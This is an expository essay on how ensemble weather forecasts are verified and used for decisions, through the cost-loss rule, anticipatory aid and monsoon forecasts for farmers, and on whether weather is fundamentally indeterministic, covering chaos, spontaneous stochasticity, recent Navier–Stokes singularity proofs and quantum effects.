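### Too few independent cases

A weather pattern can last for days and cover half a continent, so a thousand forecasts may contain far less evidence than a thousand separate trials. If errors on successive days have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further day, the effective number of cases is

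n × (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) = n/3

A 90-day season then provides about as much evidence as 30 independent days. Neighbouring weather stations also add less evidence than the same number of independent stations would, since a single misplaced storm can spoil the forecasts for hundreds of them. If standard significance tests ignore this dependence, chance differences will often appear real.

A test is more reliable when it covers a long period. ECMWF compared the November 2024 version of its forecasting system with the previous one using more than 400 ensemble forecasts from June 2022 to August 2024. Comparing both versions on the same dates also removes much of the variation that arises because some weather is harder to forecast.

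Checking the probabilities of rare events takes far more cases. If a system correctly gives an event a 1 per cent chance on each of 100 independent occasions, there is about a 37 per cent chance that the event will never occur. If the true chance on each occasion is 2 per cent, there is still a 13 per cent chance that it will never occur, so its absence hardly distinguishes a correct probability from one that is half the true value. Even 300 occasions without the event are only just enough to suggest that its chance is below 1 per cent.

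For this reason, centres often test their forecasts on less extreme events. ECMWF checks its index of extreme weather against values that exceed the 95th percentile of each station's climate, which happens about once in 20 days. This gives many more cases, but good results at that level do not guarantee good probabilities for a storm expected once in 50 years.

When an event is rare, the large number of cases without it can also make warnings look better than they are. Suppose an event happens 10 times in 10,000 cases, and a system issues 100 warnings and catches nine of the events. Its false alarm rate, the share of cases without an event in which it issued a warning, is only 0.9 per cent, even though 91 per cent of its warnings are false. For tropical cyclones, Haiden and colleagues therefore report the share of warnings that are false as well as the more usual false alarm rate.

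## Using the probabilities to make a decision

Even with a reliable probability, the user has to decide how high it must be before protection is worth paying for. Suppose that protecting a warehouse against flooding costs C, and that an unprotected warehouse loses L in a flood. Protection costs C whether or not the flood comes. Doing nothing costs L with probability p, or pL on average. Protection is therefore the cheaper choice when

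p > C/L

This is the cost-loss rule, and C/L is the user's cost-loss ratio. The *GenCast* (2023) paper uses the rule to test GenCast's forecasts and cites work on the rule from as early as 1952.

Suppose protecting the warehouse costs £20,000 (C), a flood would cause a loss of £100,000 without protection (L), and floods happen on 10 per cent of occasions. The owner should protect the warehouse whenever the forecast probability of a flood is above 20 per cent. Never protecting costs £10,000 per occasion on average, and always protecting costs £20,000. With perfect foresight, the owner would pay for protection only before a flood, at an average cost of £2,000 per occasion.

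Now suppose that a reliable forecast gives a 50 per cent chance of flooding on a fifth of occasions and zero on the rest. The owner protects the warehouse only when the forecast is 50 per cent, at an average cost of £4,000 across all occasions. Half of those payments are unnecessary, but the owner still saves an average of £6,000 compared with never protecting. Perfect foresight would have saved £8,000, so the forecast provides 75 per cent of the possible saving.

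### The same forecast for different users

Meteorologists call this percentage the relative economic value of a forecast. *Statistical post-processing of heat index ensemble forecasts* (2020) defines it from three average expenses:

value = (E_clim − E_forecast) / (E_clim − E_perfect)

E_clim is the expense of a user who knows only how often the event happens and always makes the cheaper of the two choices. To measure E_forecast from past cases, *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a study of six-hour forecasts of extreme rain, counts the hits, false alarms and misses:

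E_forecast = [(hits + false alarms) × C + misses × L] / number of cases

The table applies these formulas to four users who face the same floods, receive the same forecast and would each lose £100,000.

| Cost of protection | Average cost without a forecast | With the forecast | With perfect foresight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | £5,000 (always protect) | £1,000 | £500 | 89% |
| £20,000 | £10,000 (never protect) | £4,000 | £2,000 | 75% |
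| £40,000 | £10,000 (never protect) | £8,000 | £4,000 | 33% |
| £60,000 | £10,000 (never protect) | £10,000 | £6,000 | 0% |

The last user gains nothing, because a 50 per cent chance of saving £100,000 does not justify spending £60,000. The first user gains most, because they can safely skip protection on the other four-fifths of occasions.

A forecaster who announces only "flood" or "no flood" has to choose one probability threshold for everyone. If the chance is 30 per cent and the announcement is "no flood", the first two users will wrongly leave their property unprotected. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares a learned ensemble with Aardvark, a learned model that makes a single forecast. One day ahead, the single forecast had value only for users with ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble had value for ratios between 0.01 and 0.89. The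 advantage was smaller for strong winds, where the single forecast was useful for ratios from 0.08 to 0.28 and the ensemble from 0.04 to 0.25. From day 7, neither had any value for strong winds.

Published values can be somewhat optimistic. The GenCast paper, like many others, tries every probability threshold on the test cases and reports the best result for each ratio, whereas users have to choose their threshold before they see the outcomes. Trying every threshold still makes sense for an ensemble whose probabilities are not quite reliable. If an ensemble gives a probability of 10 per cent whenever the true chance of a flood is 50 per cent, the warehouse owner who takes it literally never protects and gains nothing. An owner who has learned from past forecasts what "10 per cent" means gets the full 75 per cent.

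There is also a direct link with the Brier score. Set L to 1, so that a user's ratio α is also the cost of protection, and suppose that users' ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those with α below p protect, and the others lose 1 if the event happens. Averaged over all users, the expense is p²/2 + o(1 − p), where o is again the outcome, 1 or 0. Perfect foresight would cost o/2. The difference is

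(p − o)²/2

which is half the Brier score for that forecast. As *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) notes, the value over all such users therefore equals the Brier skill score, the fraction by which the forecast improves on climatology's Brier score. In the flood example the Brier score is 0.05 and climatology's is 0.09, so the overall value is 44 per cent. Real users are unlikely to be spread so evenly, and the forecast with the better Brier score may be the worse one for a particular user.

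### Where the simple rule fails

Protection often prevents only part of the damage. If sandbags cost £20,000 and would prevent £60,000 of a £100,000 loss, the owner should compare the cost with the £60,000, which raises the probability threshold for using them from 20 to 33 per cent.

False alarms can also do harm beyond the money wasted on protection, because people may ignore the next warning. Suppose that each false alarm does £10,000 worth of damage to future cooperation, and call this amount k. Acting then costs C if the event happens and C + k if it doesn't, so the threshold becomes (C + k)/(L + k), or 27 per cent. In practice k is hard to estimate, but a low threshold makes frequent false alarms unavoidable, since an event with a 20 per cent chance fails to happen four times out of five.

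The rule also assumes that the user must decide now. Suppose the chance of a flood is 30 per cent today, and tomorrow's forecast is equally likely to be 0 or 60 per cent. Protection costs £20,000 today or £30,000 tomorrow. Although 30 per cent is above today's threshold, waiting is better because the owner has an even chance of paying £30,000 or nothing, which averages £15,000. People who follow successive forecasts in this way have another reason to prefer ensembles. Buizza and Richardson report that the ensemble mean generally changes less from one day's forecast to the next than a single forecast does, so it should cause fewer reversals.

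The most serious objection is that minimising the average expense is the wrong aim for someone a single loss could ruin. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a farmer deciding whether to insure against drought.

| | No drought | Drought |
|---|---|---|
| Income without insurance | 100 | 0 |
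| Income with insurance | 81 | 16 |

Insurance lowers the farmer's income by 19 in a normal year and raises it by 16 in a drought, so it raises average income only if the chance of drought is above 19/35, or 54 per cent. But the farmer's wellbeing is the square root of income, so a fall in income from 16 to 0 reduces wellbeing far more than a fall from 100 to 84. Wellbeing is 10 in a normal year and 0 in a drought without insurance, and 9 and 4 with it. Insurance therefore raises average wellbeing if the chance of drought is above 20 per cent.

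The forecast in this example has the same probabilities as the flood forecast. It gives a 50 per cent chance of drought on one occasion in five, and the farmer buys insurance only on those occasions. Compared with never insuring, this lowers average income from 90 to 89.7 but raises average wellbeing from 9 to 9.3. If only income were measured, the forecast would appear to have slightly harmed the farmer.

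### Sending aid before the flood

Relief agencies used to wait for a disaster before sending help, partly because single forecasts were too unreliable to act on. Palmer describes how they now practise anticipatory action: they use a cost-benefit analysis to set a threshold probability in advance, and send supplies if the ensemble's forecast probability exceeds it. Agreeing on the threshold, the recipients and the funding beforehand avoids arguments when a disaster is imminent.

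Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early?*, studied cash payments for flooding in Bangladesh in July 2020. The World Food Programme (WFP) and its partners had agreed on two triggers for the Jamuna River. They would begin preparations if forecasts made 10 days ahead gave more than a 50 per cent chance that the river would exceed its one-in-five-year flow for three days. They would release the money if the water level was forecast to be at least 0.85 metres above the official danger level five days later. The forecasts met the first condition on 4 July and the second on 11 July. Starting on 14 July, the WFP sent 23,434 poor households mobile payments equal to about two weeks of food spending. In the previous year's flood, cash had arrived 100 days after the peak.

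About three months later, children in households selected for the payment were 5 per cent more likely to have eaten at least three meals the day before. Reported life satisfaction was 18.7 per cent higher. In a later survey of a smaller sample, these households were 62 per cent less likely to recall going a whole day without food during the flood. They had also been more likely to move people and livestock to safety.

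The study compared recipients with households on the same aid lists that had no working account with the one payment company the WFP used, rather than assigning payments at random. The two groups were similar in most measured respects, but the recipients had slightly more schooling and may have differed in other ways. Because the comparison households got no payment from the programme, the study cannot separate the benefit of getting cash early from the benefit of getting cash at all. According to *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?* (Humphrey and Kurtz, 2026), earlier evaluations typically compared recipients with households that got no aid, while newer ones compare aid given before the shock with aid given after it.

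*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the newer kind. It randomly assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive the same sum either within days of the flood peak or at least a month later. While the later group was still waiting, the early group's diet score was 2.4 per cent higher, though the difference was only marginally significant. The early group also relied 6.8 per cent less on coping strategies such as cutting back on food, and its life satisfaction was 0.18 standard deviations higher. Once both groups had been paid, they were about equally well off.

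In Nepal the early money arrived just after the peak, so the benefit came from speed, not from preparation before the flood. The trial chose all its recipients beforehand and paid them only after a flood trigger, so it does not show how much an agency loses by acting on wrong forecasts. An agency needs that figure to set its threshold. For cash the loss may be fairly small, because a poor household can use the money even if the flood never comes. Suppose a £100 payment does £250 worth of good for a flooded household and £80 worth for a dry one. If p is the probability of flooding, paying is worthwhile when 250p + 80(1 − p) exceeds 100, which means when p is above about 12 per cent. If the payment were useless to a dry household, the threshold would be 40 per cent.

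### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent weekly forecasts of the start of the monsoon to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. A farmer who plants after the first rain can lose the crop if a long dry spell follows, so the forecasts gave the probability that lasting rain would begin in each of the next few weeks. A 30 per cent chance of a false start might be too risky for a family that lives entirely off its land, but acceptable to one with a wage earner in town. The forecaster does not know each family's circumstances. Aitken and colleagues prove that, on average, no farmer does worse with reliable probabilities than with a yes-or-no message based on them.

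Farmers know whether the rain has started, but an ordinary climatological forecast doesn't take this into account. In one region at about 18°N, the historical record gives a 9 per cent chance that the monsoon will begin in the week after 26 June. If it has not begun by then, the chance rises to 42 per cent, because the earlier dates are no longer possible. Some farmers take official forecasts at face value, so a forecast that improves on the 9 per cent estimate but not on the 42 per cent one could leave them worse informed than before. Aitken and colleagues therefore required the forecasts to beat a baseline that they updated as the season went on.

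*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) tested six learned or partly learned models on local monsoon dates and helped the project choose two, ECMWF's AIFS and NeuralGCM. On their own, these models did not reliably beat the updated baseline beyond the first week. Aitken and colleagues combined the models' rainfall forecasts with the baseline in a regression that could weight each source differently at each lead time. In tests on 2000–2024, the combination's Brier score at one week ahead was about 15 per cent better than the baseline's, and at four weeks it was slightly better.

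The 2025 monsoon reached the Indian mainland eight days early, then stalled for more than two weeks. The forecasts' Brier score that year was about 20 per cent better than that of fixed climatology. Fixed climatology is easier to beat than the updated baseline, and the unusual season made it particularly easy to beat.

There is less evidence about what farmers did with the forecasts. India's Press Information Bureau (PIB) reports that 31 to 52 per cent of surveyed farmers adjusted their sowing and land preparation, but those figures are self-reported and have no comparison group. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a randomised comparison in the state of Odisha between 1,007 farmers in areas that received voice calls as well as text messages and 1,051 in areas that received only texts. This comparison can measure what the calls added, but not the effect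 of having a forecast at all.

An earlier randomised trial of a seasonal forecast in Telangana gives stronger evidence. The Innovation Commission (2025) reports that farmers who had expected a shorter season than the forecast predicted spent 34 per cent more before the harvest. Those who had expected a longer season adjusted in the opposite direction. Aitken and colleagues regard changed decisions as a better test of a forecast than one season's profits, which depend heavily on that year's weather. But their argument holds only if the probabilities are reliable and farmers understand them, since a misunderstood forecast can also change decisions.

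### What people think a probability means

In American forecasts, a 30 per cent chance of rain normally means that any given place in the area has a 30 per cent chance of measurable rain during the stated period. For *A 30% chance of rain tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what the phrase meant. New York was the only city where most people chose the meteorologists' meaning, that it rains on three out of ten days like tomorrow. In the European cities, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30 per cent of the time, followed by rain over 30 per cent of the area.

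Some of these mistakes are more harmful than others. Someone who thinks a 30 per cent chance of rain means that rain will cover 30 per cent of the region will still make the right decision with the cost-loss rule, because if nobody knows which part will get rain, each resident has a 30 per cent chance of getting wet. Someone who expects rain for 30 per cent of the day thinks that some rain is certain, and will protect against it far too often.

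People can make good use of probabilities. In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) asked volunteers to play the manager of a road maintenance company, who could pay to salt the roads or risk a larger penalty if ice formed. Across three experiments, volunteers who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only a predicted temperature, and they trusted the forecast more. Advice on whether to salt did not help on its own, but volunteers did best when they had both the advice and the probability. The volunteers knew their exact costs and losses, which few people do when a real storm approaches.

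Maps cause other misunderstandings. The US National Hurricane Center's traditional track cone shows where the centre of a storm will probably go, and is wide enough to contain the track about two-thirds of the time. It does not show the storm's size or the area at risk. Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2007) examined how Floridians read the cone during the 2004 hurricane season, when many paid too much attention to the line down the middle. Hurricane Charley came ashore well south of that line but still inside the cone, surprising people who had expected it to hit Tampa.

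Ruginski and colleagues (2016) showed people different displays of the same hurricane forecast and asked them to estimate the damage at an offshore oil rig. Those who saw a cone were more likely to think that the storm would grow, because the cone widens with time. Showing a set of possible tracks reduced this mistake, but Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) found that people then expected more damage at a place if one of the drawn tracks happened to cross it. Aitken and colleagues conclude from such research that people can interpret probabilities but that wording and context matter, so forecasters should test their messages before sending them.

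### When the probability belongs only to the model

Every calculation so far has treated p as the chance that an event happens in the world. Thompson and Smith, in *Escape from model-land*, warn that the share of simulations in which an event occurs describes the model. Using that share directly as a real probability amounts to judging that the model is perfect. They are especially concerned about "Big Surprises", events that the model cannot produce and so gives zero probability. Part of their case relies on the disputed hawkmoth effect, but this warning requires only that models leave some things out.

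Their preferred remedy is to test the model repeatedly on outcomes not used to build it, and to publish its limitations along with the forecast. Daily weather forecasts can be tested this way, and where their record is good, the cost-loss rule can safely use the corrected probabilities. Using raw counts is riskier. In the earlier example of a town's temperature, correction raised the chance of exceeding 30 degrees from 7 to 25 per cent, which would reverse the decision of anyone with a cost-loss ratio of 0.2.

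Thompson and Smith recommend asking experts how far to trust a model when nobody can test its forecasts in time. They cite a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in which experts gave only about a two-thirds chance that global temperature in 2100 would fall within the models' 90 per cent range. This raises the chance of a temperature outside the range from 10 to about 33 per cent. If half of that lies on the warm side, the chance of warming above the range rises from 5 to about 17 per cent. A planner with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 would then pay for protection based on the experts' figure, but not based on the models'. The experts' figure is a judgement that no record can confirm, so it is sensible to check whether a somewhat different figure would change the decision.

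Some decisions are better made without a forecast. Thompson and Smith worked with the START Network, a group of humanitarian charities that decides within 72 hours of an alert whether to release funds. They found that heatwave forecasts for Pakistan were good enough several days ahead to leave time for this process and for useful action afterwards. For some other hazards and regions, they expect the forecast to contain almost no information at the lead time the charities need. In those cases they advise basing the decision on social, economic and practical considerations, because studying the forecast would only delay the aid.

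## Telling lack of knowledge from genuine chance

A 30 per cent chance of rain may reflect lack of knowledge or genuine chance. The uncertainty is epistemic if the present state of the atmosphere already settles whether it will rain, but forecasters don't know that state well enough to tell. More knowledge would then reduce their uncertainty. If the complete present state and the laws of nature leave both outcomes open, there is indeterminacy. An ensemble works the same way in either case, so its success does not show which is right.

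### Determinism without prediction

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of everything in the universe at one moment, and could analyse it all. Nothing would be uncertain to it. Laplace put this near the start of the book because he thought people need probabilities only to make up for their ignorance.

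Determinism is separate from perfect prediction, although Laplace's intellect combines them. *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?* (Werndl, 2009) uses a standard definition, under which a system is deterministic if any two solutions that agree at one time agree at all later times. The definition does not require that anyone can measure the state or calculate what follows.

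James Clerk Maxwell wrote in *Matter and Motion* (1876) that even if the same causes always produce the same effects, similar causes need not produce similar effects. His example was a set of railway points, where a small displacement sends a train into another one instead of along its proper course. Henri Poincaré applied the idea to weather in *Science and Method* (1908). He argued that a temperature difference of a tenth of a degree in one place could decide where a cyclone strikes, and that people attribute the result to chance because nobody can measure that finely.

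In a deterministic chaotic model, probabilities therefore describe what someone knows about the state. Suppose one forecaster knows only that the map 4x(1 − x) starts somewhere between 0.30 and 0.31, and another knows that it starts at exactly 0.3. The first would be right to give a 60 per cent chance that x will be below 0.1 after six steps. The second can calculate that x will be 0.32, and would be right to give a 0 per cent chance.

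However, such probabilities are more than personal opinion. Poincaré considered a needle spinning over a dial with many narrow red and black sectors. Nobody knows exactly how hard the needle was pushed, but almost any smooth distribution of pushes gives red and black nearly equal chances. People with different beliefs about the push should therefore agree on the probability, even though the push determines the result.

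### What chaos adds

Many systems that are not chaotic also become unpredictable. If an observer knows a runner's constant speed only to within 1 per cent, the runner could be anywhere on the track after 100 laps. Werndl examines several common accounts of what is new about unpredictability in chaotic systems, including the rapid separation of nearby trajectories, and rejects them all.

Her own answer uses a property called mixing. Let B be an event now, such as "x is between 0.30 and 0.31", and let A be an event n steps later. A system is mixing if, for every A and B that have some chance of happening,

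P(A after n steps | B now) → P(A) as n grows

The left side is the probability of A for someone who knows that B happened, and the right side is A's long-run frequency. In a mixing system, knowing about B eventually has no effect on the probability of A. The table shows this for the first forecaster, who treats all starting values between 0.30 and 0.31 as about equally likely.

| Steps ahead | Chance that x is below 0.1 |
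|---|---|
| 4 | 100% |
| 5 | 100% |
| 6 | 60% |
| 7 | 37% |
| 8 | 23% |
| 10 | 22% |
| Long-run frequency | 20.5% |

The observer can no longer say where the runner is, but still knows the runner's speed to within 1 per cent, and so roughly how long the next lap will take. Under mixing, no such information survives. Werndl concludes that chaos adds a further limit on prediction, because all sufficiently distant past events become approximately irrelevant to predicting any event.

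This describes well what happens to a weather ensemble as it spreads towards climatology. But it applies only in the limit of long lead times and doesn't show how soon old information becomes useless. It is also not evidence of indeterminacy, because a narrower starting range keeps the forecast informative for longer, and an exact starting value keeps it informative indefinitely.

### Lorenz's stronger claim

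In the map, an observer could in principle find evidence of determinism by measuring more accurately and seeing the forecast reach further each time. Lorenz argued in 1969 that some fluid systems would not provide even this evidence, because the butterfly effect stops the forecast at the same horizon however accurate the measurement. He concluded that such a system becomes practically indistinguishable from a random one, as Ortiz, Campolina and Mailybaev (2025) summarise it in *Spontaneous stochasticity in the fluctuating Navier-Stokes equations on a logarithmic lattice*.

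The claim is about what observers can find out. Lorenz's equations were deterministic, and he did not say that the atmosphere is indeterministic. He based the claim on a calculation with a simplified model, and more detailed simulations have since supported the result over the range of scales they can represent.

Two simple equations show how a deterministic rule can come so close to chance. If dx/dt = x, a small error grows exponentially, as in ordinary chaos, but if dx/dt = x^(1/3), its relative growth rate becomes infinite as x approaches zero. The second equation has the same form as the rule that Brisch and Kantz fitted to errors in weather forecasts. The table shows the value of x after 1.5 units of time.

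| Starting value | dx/dt = x | dx/dt = x^(1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0045 | 1.015 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.0000000045 | 1.0000015 |
| 0 | 0 | anything from −1 to 1 |

In the first equation, shrinking the initial push shrinks the result in proportion. In the second, even the slightest push takes x to about 1 if it is positive and about −1 if it is negative. If x starts at exactly zero, it can stay there for any length of time and then leave in either direction. All these paths satisfy the equation, so the equation does not meet the definition of determinism at that point.

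Suppose the push comes from a tiny random disturbance that is equally likely to be positive or negative. The outcome is close to 1 half the time and close to −1 half the time, and this remains true as the disturbance shrinks towards zero. Physicists call this persistent randomness spontaneous stochasticity. The equation alone gives only the possible outcomes, and their probabilities come from the vanishing noise.

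### From molecules to large eddies

The thermal motion of air molecules constantly creates tiny disturbances. Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, asked whether these disturbances are enough to make large eddies unpredictable. They used values typical of the lowest kilometre or so of the atmosphere, where the wind is turbulent. In equations scaled to the largest eddies, the strength of the thermal noise was about 2.6 × 10⁻³⁹, which seems small enough to ignore.

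The Reynolds number, which compares the effects of inertia and viscosity in a flow, was about 230 million. They report that the best direct simulations with thermal noise reach only about 500, so they used a shell model, which represents all motions of a given size with a single complex number. Each shell represents eddies half as large as those in the shell before, so a little over twenty shells cover the range from a kilometre down to the size at which viscosity dominates.

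Many runs started from the same state, with different random noise in each. As the Reynolds number rose and the noise fell accordingly, the results converged on a fixed probability distribution rather than a single value. The distribution was the same for two different kinds of noise. The variations were 10,000 to 100,000 times as large as the noise could have caused directly at that scale, so the flow must have amplified them from much smaller eddies.

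For eddies larger than about 10 cm, the time taken to become random was

t = 3.4 ε^(−1/3) ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ is the eddy's size in metres and ε is the rate at which turbulence turns energy into heat, here 0.04 in SI units. The formula gives about 2 seconds for a 10 cm eddy, 10 seconds for a 1 m eddy and 17 minutes for a 1 km eddy. The strength of the noise does not appear in it. Bandak and colleagues estimate that the effect would disappear only if the noise were smaller than about e^(−√Re), where Re is the Reynolds number. For this part of the atmosphere, that is a decimal point followed by more than 6,500 zeros.

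Ortiz and colleagues used a model closer to the real equations. It keeps the form of the three-dimensional equations of fluid motion but allows only wavenumbers that increase by a constant factor, about 1.618, in each direction. This logarithmic lattice covers an enormous range of scales with few wavenumbers. The flow again stayed random as viscosity and noise became smaller, and its distributions agreed for different noise settings. The randomness appeared immediately when the starting flow was rough, with too much small-scale variation for a smooth solution to exist. For smooth starting flows, they studied the randomness after the flow had formed a singularity, a point at which some quantity becomes infinite.

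These are simulations of simplified systems, and it is only a conjecture that real air behaves the same way. A shell model does not represent position or direction, and a logarithmic lattice leaves out most of the interactions between eddies. Bandak and colleagues also started their simulations from states that were already rough down to very small scales. That is reasonable for air that is already turbulent, but it means we can learn little from the experiment about how quickly thermal noise would disturb a calm flow.

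The simulations by Bandak and colleagues support the claim that a description of a fluid that leaves out its molecules, however detailed it is otherwise, may not determine what the large eddies do. The random numbers in their model stand for the motions of molecules that nobody has tracked. If those motions follow deterministic laws, a complete description of the molecules would still determine the weather. Bandak and colleagues write that their results suggest "an essential indeterminism of turbulent flows", which goes too far if it means that the outcome is undetermined even given the complete physical state.

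### A singularity is not a second future

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of a viscous fluid, treating the fluid as continuous. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for settling whether the equations' solutions in three dimensions always remain smooth, a question still open when Palmer wrote in 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal AI system had proved that they do not, and also published a version of the proof checked in the proof language Lean.

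The theorem in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* concerns a fluid that starts at rest. For any viscosity, there is a smooth force that acts only in a limited region for a limited time and makes the fluid's speed grow without bound as time approaches 1. The total energy stays finite throughout. Lei and Ren (2026) later gave a shorter proof in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*.

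The singularity forms in a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches along its axis. If τ is the time remaining, the vortex's typical dimensions change as follows, where h is a fixed positive number below 1/100:

width ∝ τ^(1/2), height ∝ τ^(1/2 − h), speed ∝ τ^(−1/2 − h)

The core's energy is proportional to its volume (width² × height) times its speed squared, which scales as τ^(1/2 − 3h). With h = 0.005, a millionfold reduction in the remaining time τ makes the fluid about 1,070 times as fast but reduces the core's energy about 810-fold. The core can therefore reach unlimited speed without unlimited energy. The hard part of the proof is keeping the force smooth. OpenAI's construction does this with small oscillating pulses around the core, which carry momentum to where it is required.

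None of this gives the fluid more than one possible future before time 1. OpenAI proves that any other smooth solution with the same force, the same start and bounded energy must be identical to this one at every earlier moment. The reason is easiest to see from how two solutions separate. If w is the size of the difference between them, measured as the square root of its energy, and G is the steepest velocity gradient in the known flow, then

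w(t) ≤ w(0) · exp(∫₀ᵗ G(s) ds)

If the solutions start identically, w(0) is zero, and w stays zero as long as the integral is finite. If they start slightly apart, the same inequality limits how fast they separate. Making the initial error a million times smaller also makes the largest possible error at a chosen time before 1 a million times smaller. So even with a singularity at time 1, a forecast for any earlier time can be made as accurate as desired by reducing the initial error enough.

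Near the singularity, G grows roughly as speed divided by width, or τ^(−1 − h), and the integral becomes infinite. The guarantee of uniqueness then fails, but the solution may still be unique. For example, if dx/dt = x² and x starts at 1, it follows 1/(1 − t) and becomes infinite at time 1, but it has only one possible path until then. The equation dx/dt = x^(1/3) has more than one solution starting from zero, even though x stays finite.

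The inequality also qualifies Lorenz's claim. As long as a viscous flow stays smooth, better measurements can always improve the forecast. A horizon that no improvement can extend therefore requires either a rough flow or the limit of vanishing viscosity. In practice, though, the air could still behave as though the horizon were fixed, even with the best conceivable instruments. With the values that Bandak and colleagues use, typical velocity gradients are about 50 per second, so the inequality would allow an error to grow over one day by a factor with nearly two million digits.

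OpenAI's result depends on a carefully chosen force. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster published a proof that a smooth flow can form a singularity with no force at all. *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026) states that they guided the AI model Claude to the proof and supplied a Lean verification. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that a numerical calculation the proof depends on was still unreleased the day after publication. Like OpenAI's result, this one concerns whether a flow stays smooth and leaves open what happens after the singularity.

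### Flows with more than one solution

Separate work has shown that the Navier–Stokes equations can allow many futures from one starting state. The proofs concern Leray–Hopf solutions, which need not be smooth but whose energy cannot exceed the initial energy minus what viscosity has removed. Mathematicians had already found multiple solutions without that energy condition, but some of those could gain energy without a source, so they had little bearing on real fluids.

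*Nonuniqueness of Leray-Hopf solutions to the unforced incompressible 3D Navier-Stokes Equation* (2025) proved, with computer assistance, that infinitely many Leray–Hopf solutions can start from the same state with no external force. That starting flow is smooth except at a single point. *A Viscous Cascade Construction of Nonunique Leray–Hopf Solutions* (Hou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proved a similar result without a computer, using a mechanism that closely resembles Lorenz's argument.

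Hou and colleagues start with a flow made of an endless series of swirls, one inside another, that shrink towards a point. If each swirl were half as wide as the last, its fluid would move twice as fast but it would have only half the energy, so the total energy is finite. A disturbance in a tiny swirl grows because the spinning fluid there is unstable, and it then disturbs the next larger swirl. This repeats until the disturbance reaches a swirl of ordinary size. When they start the disturbance at smaller and smaller scales, its initial energy shrinks to zero, but its effect at a fixed later time does not disappear. In the limit, different solutions start from exactly the same flow and differ immediately afterwards.

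*On the non-uniqueness of solutions of the axi-symmetric swirl-free Navier-Stokes equations, II* (2026) reaches the same kind of result for flows that do not rotate about their axis of symmetry. It also explains why all these examples must have rough initial conditions. As long as a smooth solution exists, every Leray–Hopf solution with the same initial condition coincides with it, so a smooth initial condition can lead to several futures only after a singularity forms.

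Nobody has yet shown that this happens in the Navier–Stokes equations. In *Non-uniqueness for the Complex Ginzburg-Landau Equation*, Dahne and Šverák (2026) proved it for a different equation, which physicists use in optics and superconductivity and which shares several mathematical properties with Navier–Stokes. Their solution starts smooth and forms a singularity, after which it can continue in at least two ways. The proof applies to particular settings of the equation and to a starting state with infinite energy, though they expect to remove the infinite-energy restriction.

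| Equation and result | Starting state | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a smooth force (OpenAI) | At rest | One smooth solution until a singularity forms |
| Navier–Stokes without a force (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | Smooth | One smooth solution until a singularity forms |
| Navier–Stokes without a force (Hou and colleagues) | Rough at one point | Many solutions from the start |
| Complex Ginzburg–Landau (Dahne and Šverák) | Smooth | A singularity, then at least two solutions |

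Dahne and Šverák note that OpenAI's singularity is very different from theirs, so their method does not directly apply to it. The method may suit the unforced singularity better. It begins with a self-similar singularity, and Lei and Ren describe the unforced one as discretely self-similar, meaning that the flow repeats the same pattern at ever smaller sizes.

Even a proof for Navier–Stokes would not show that the atmosphere is indeterministic. OpenAI points out that no real fluid can move infinitely fast, so the equations fail as a model at a singularity, and one would then have to follow individual particles. Dahne and Šverák doubt that any rule could pick out the right continuation of their non-unique solutions, and think that what happens next depends on physics the equation leaves out. If Navier–Stokes solutions were also non-unique, the equation would be "an incomplete model". Whether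 the outcome is truly undetermined would then depend on the laws that govern the molecules.

### Whether quantum events reach the weather

Those laws belong to quantum mechanics, which gives only probabilities for events such as the decay of a radioactive atom. If such events are genuinely random and chaos amplifies them, then the weather a few weeks from now is partly random too.

A rough calculation suggests that the amplification starts quickly. Quantum mechanics does not allow a particle to have both an exact position and an exact velocity. For a particle of mass m that flies freely for a time t, the uncertainty in its final position is at least about

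√(ħt/m)

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. An air molecule typically flies for about 0.14 nanoseconds between collisions, which gives about 0.55 nanometres. The molecule is only about 0.4 nanometres wide, so the uncertainty is large enough to decide whether it hits the next molecule squarely, grazes it or misses. Andreas Albrecht and Daniel Phillips argued from similar estimates in 2014 that quantum uncertainty is the source of all everyday probabilities, including those of a coin toss.

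Bandak and colleagues simulated the next stage, from molecules to large eddies, in a simplified model. The last stage, from small disturbances to whole weather systems, takes about two weeks in the twin experiments. The evidence for the full chain is therefore uneven, and no single experiment or simulation covers all of it.

Some physicists and philosophers object that the argument takes the initial uncertainty from quantum mechanics and its amplification from classical chaos, two theories that do not fit together. The Schrödinger equation, which governs quantum states, is linear, and two quantum states that start nearly the same remain exactly as similar in an isolated system. Sensitive dependence in the classical sense is therefore absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on chaos adds that friction can damp a small effect before it grows, so amplification has to be examined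 case by case.

The objection rules out a careless version of the argument, but amplification certainly happens. A Geiger counter turns the decay of one atom into an audible click, and the click moves air. The linear equation describes this as a quantum state that contains both a click and no click. If nothing intervenes, the state would later contain two different weather patterns. The main interpretations of quantum mechanics differ on what such a state means.

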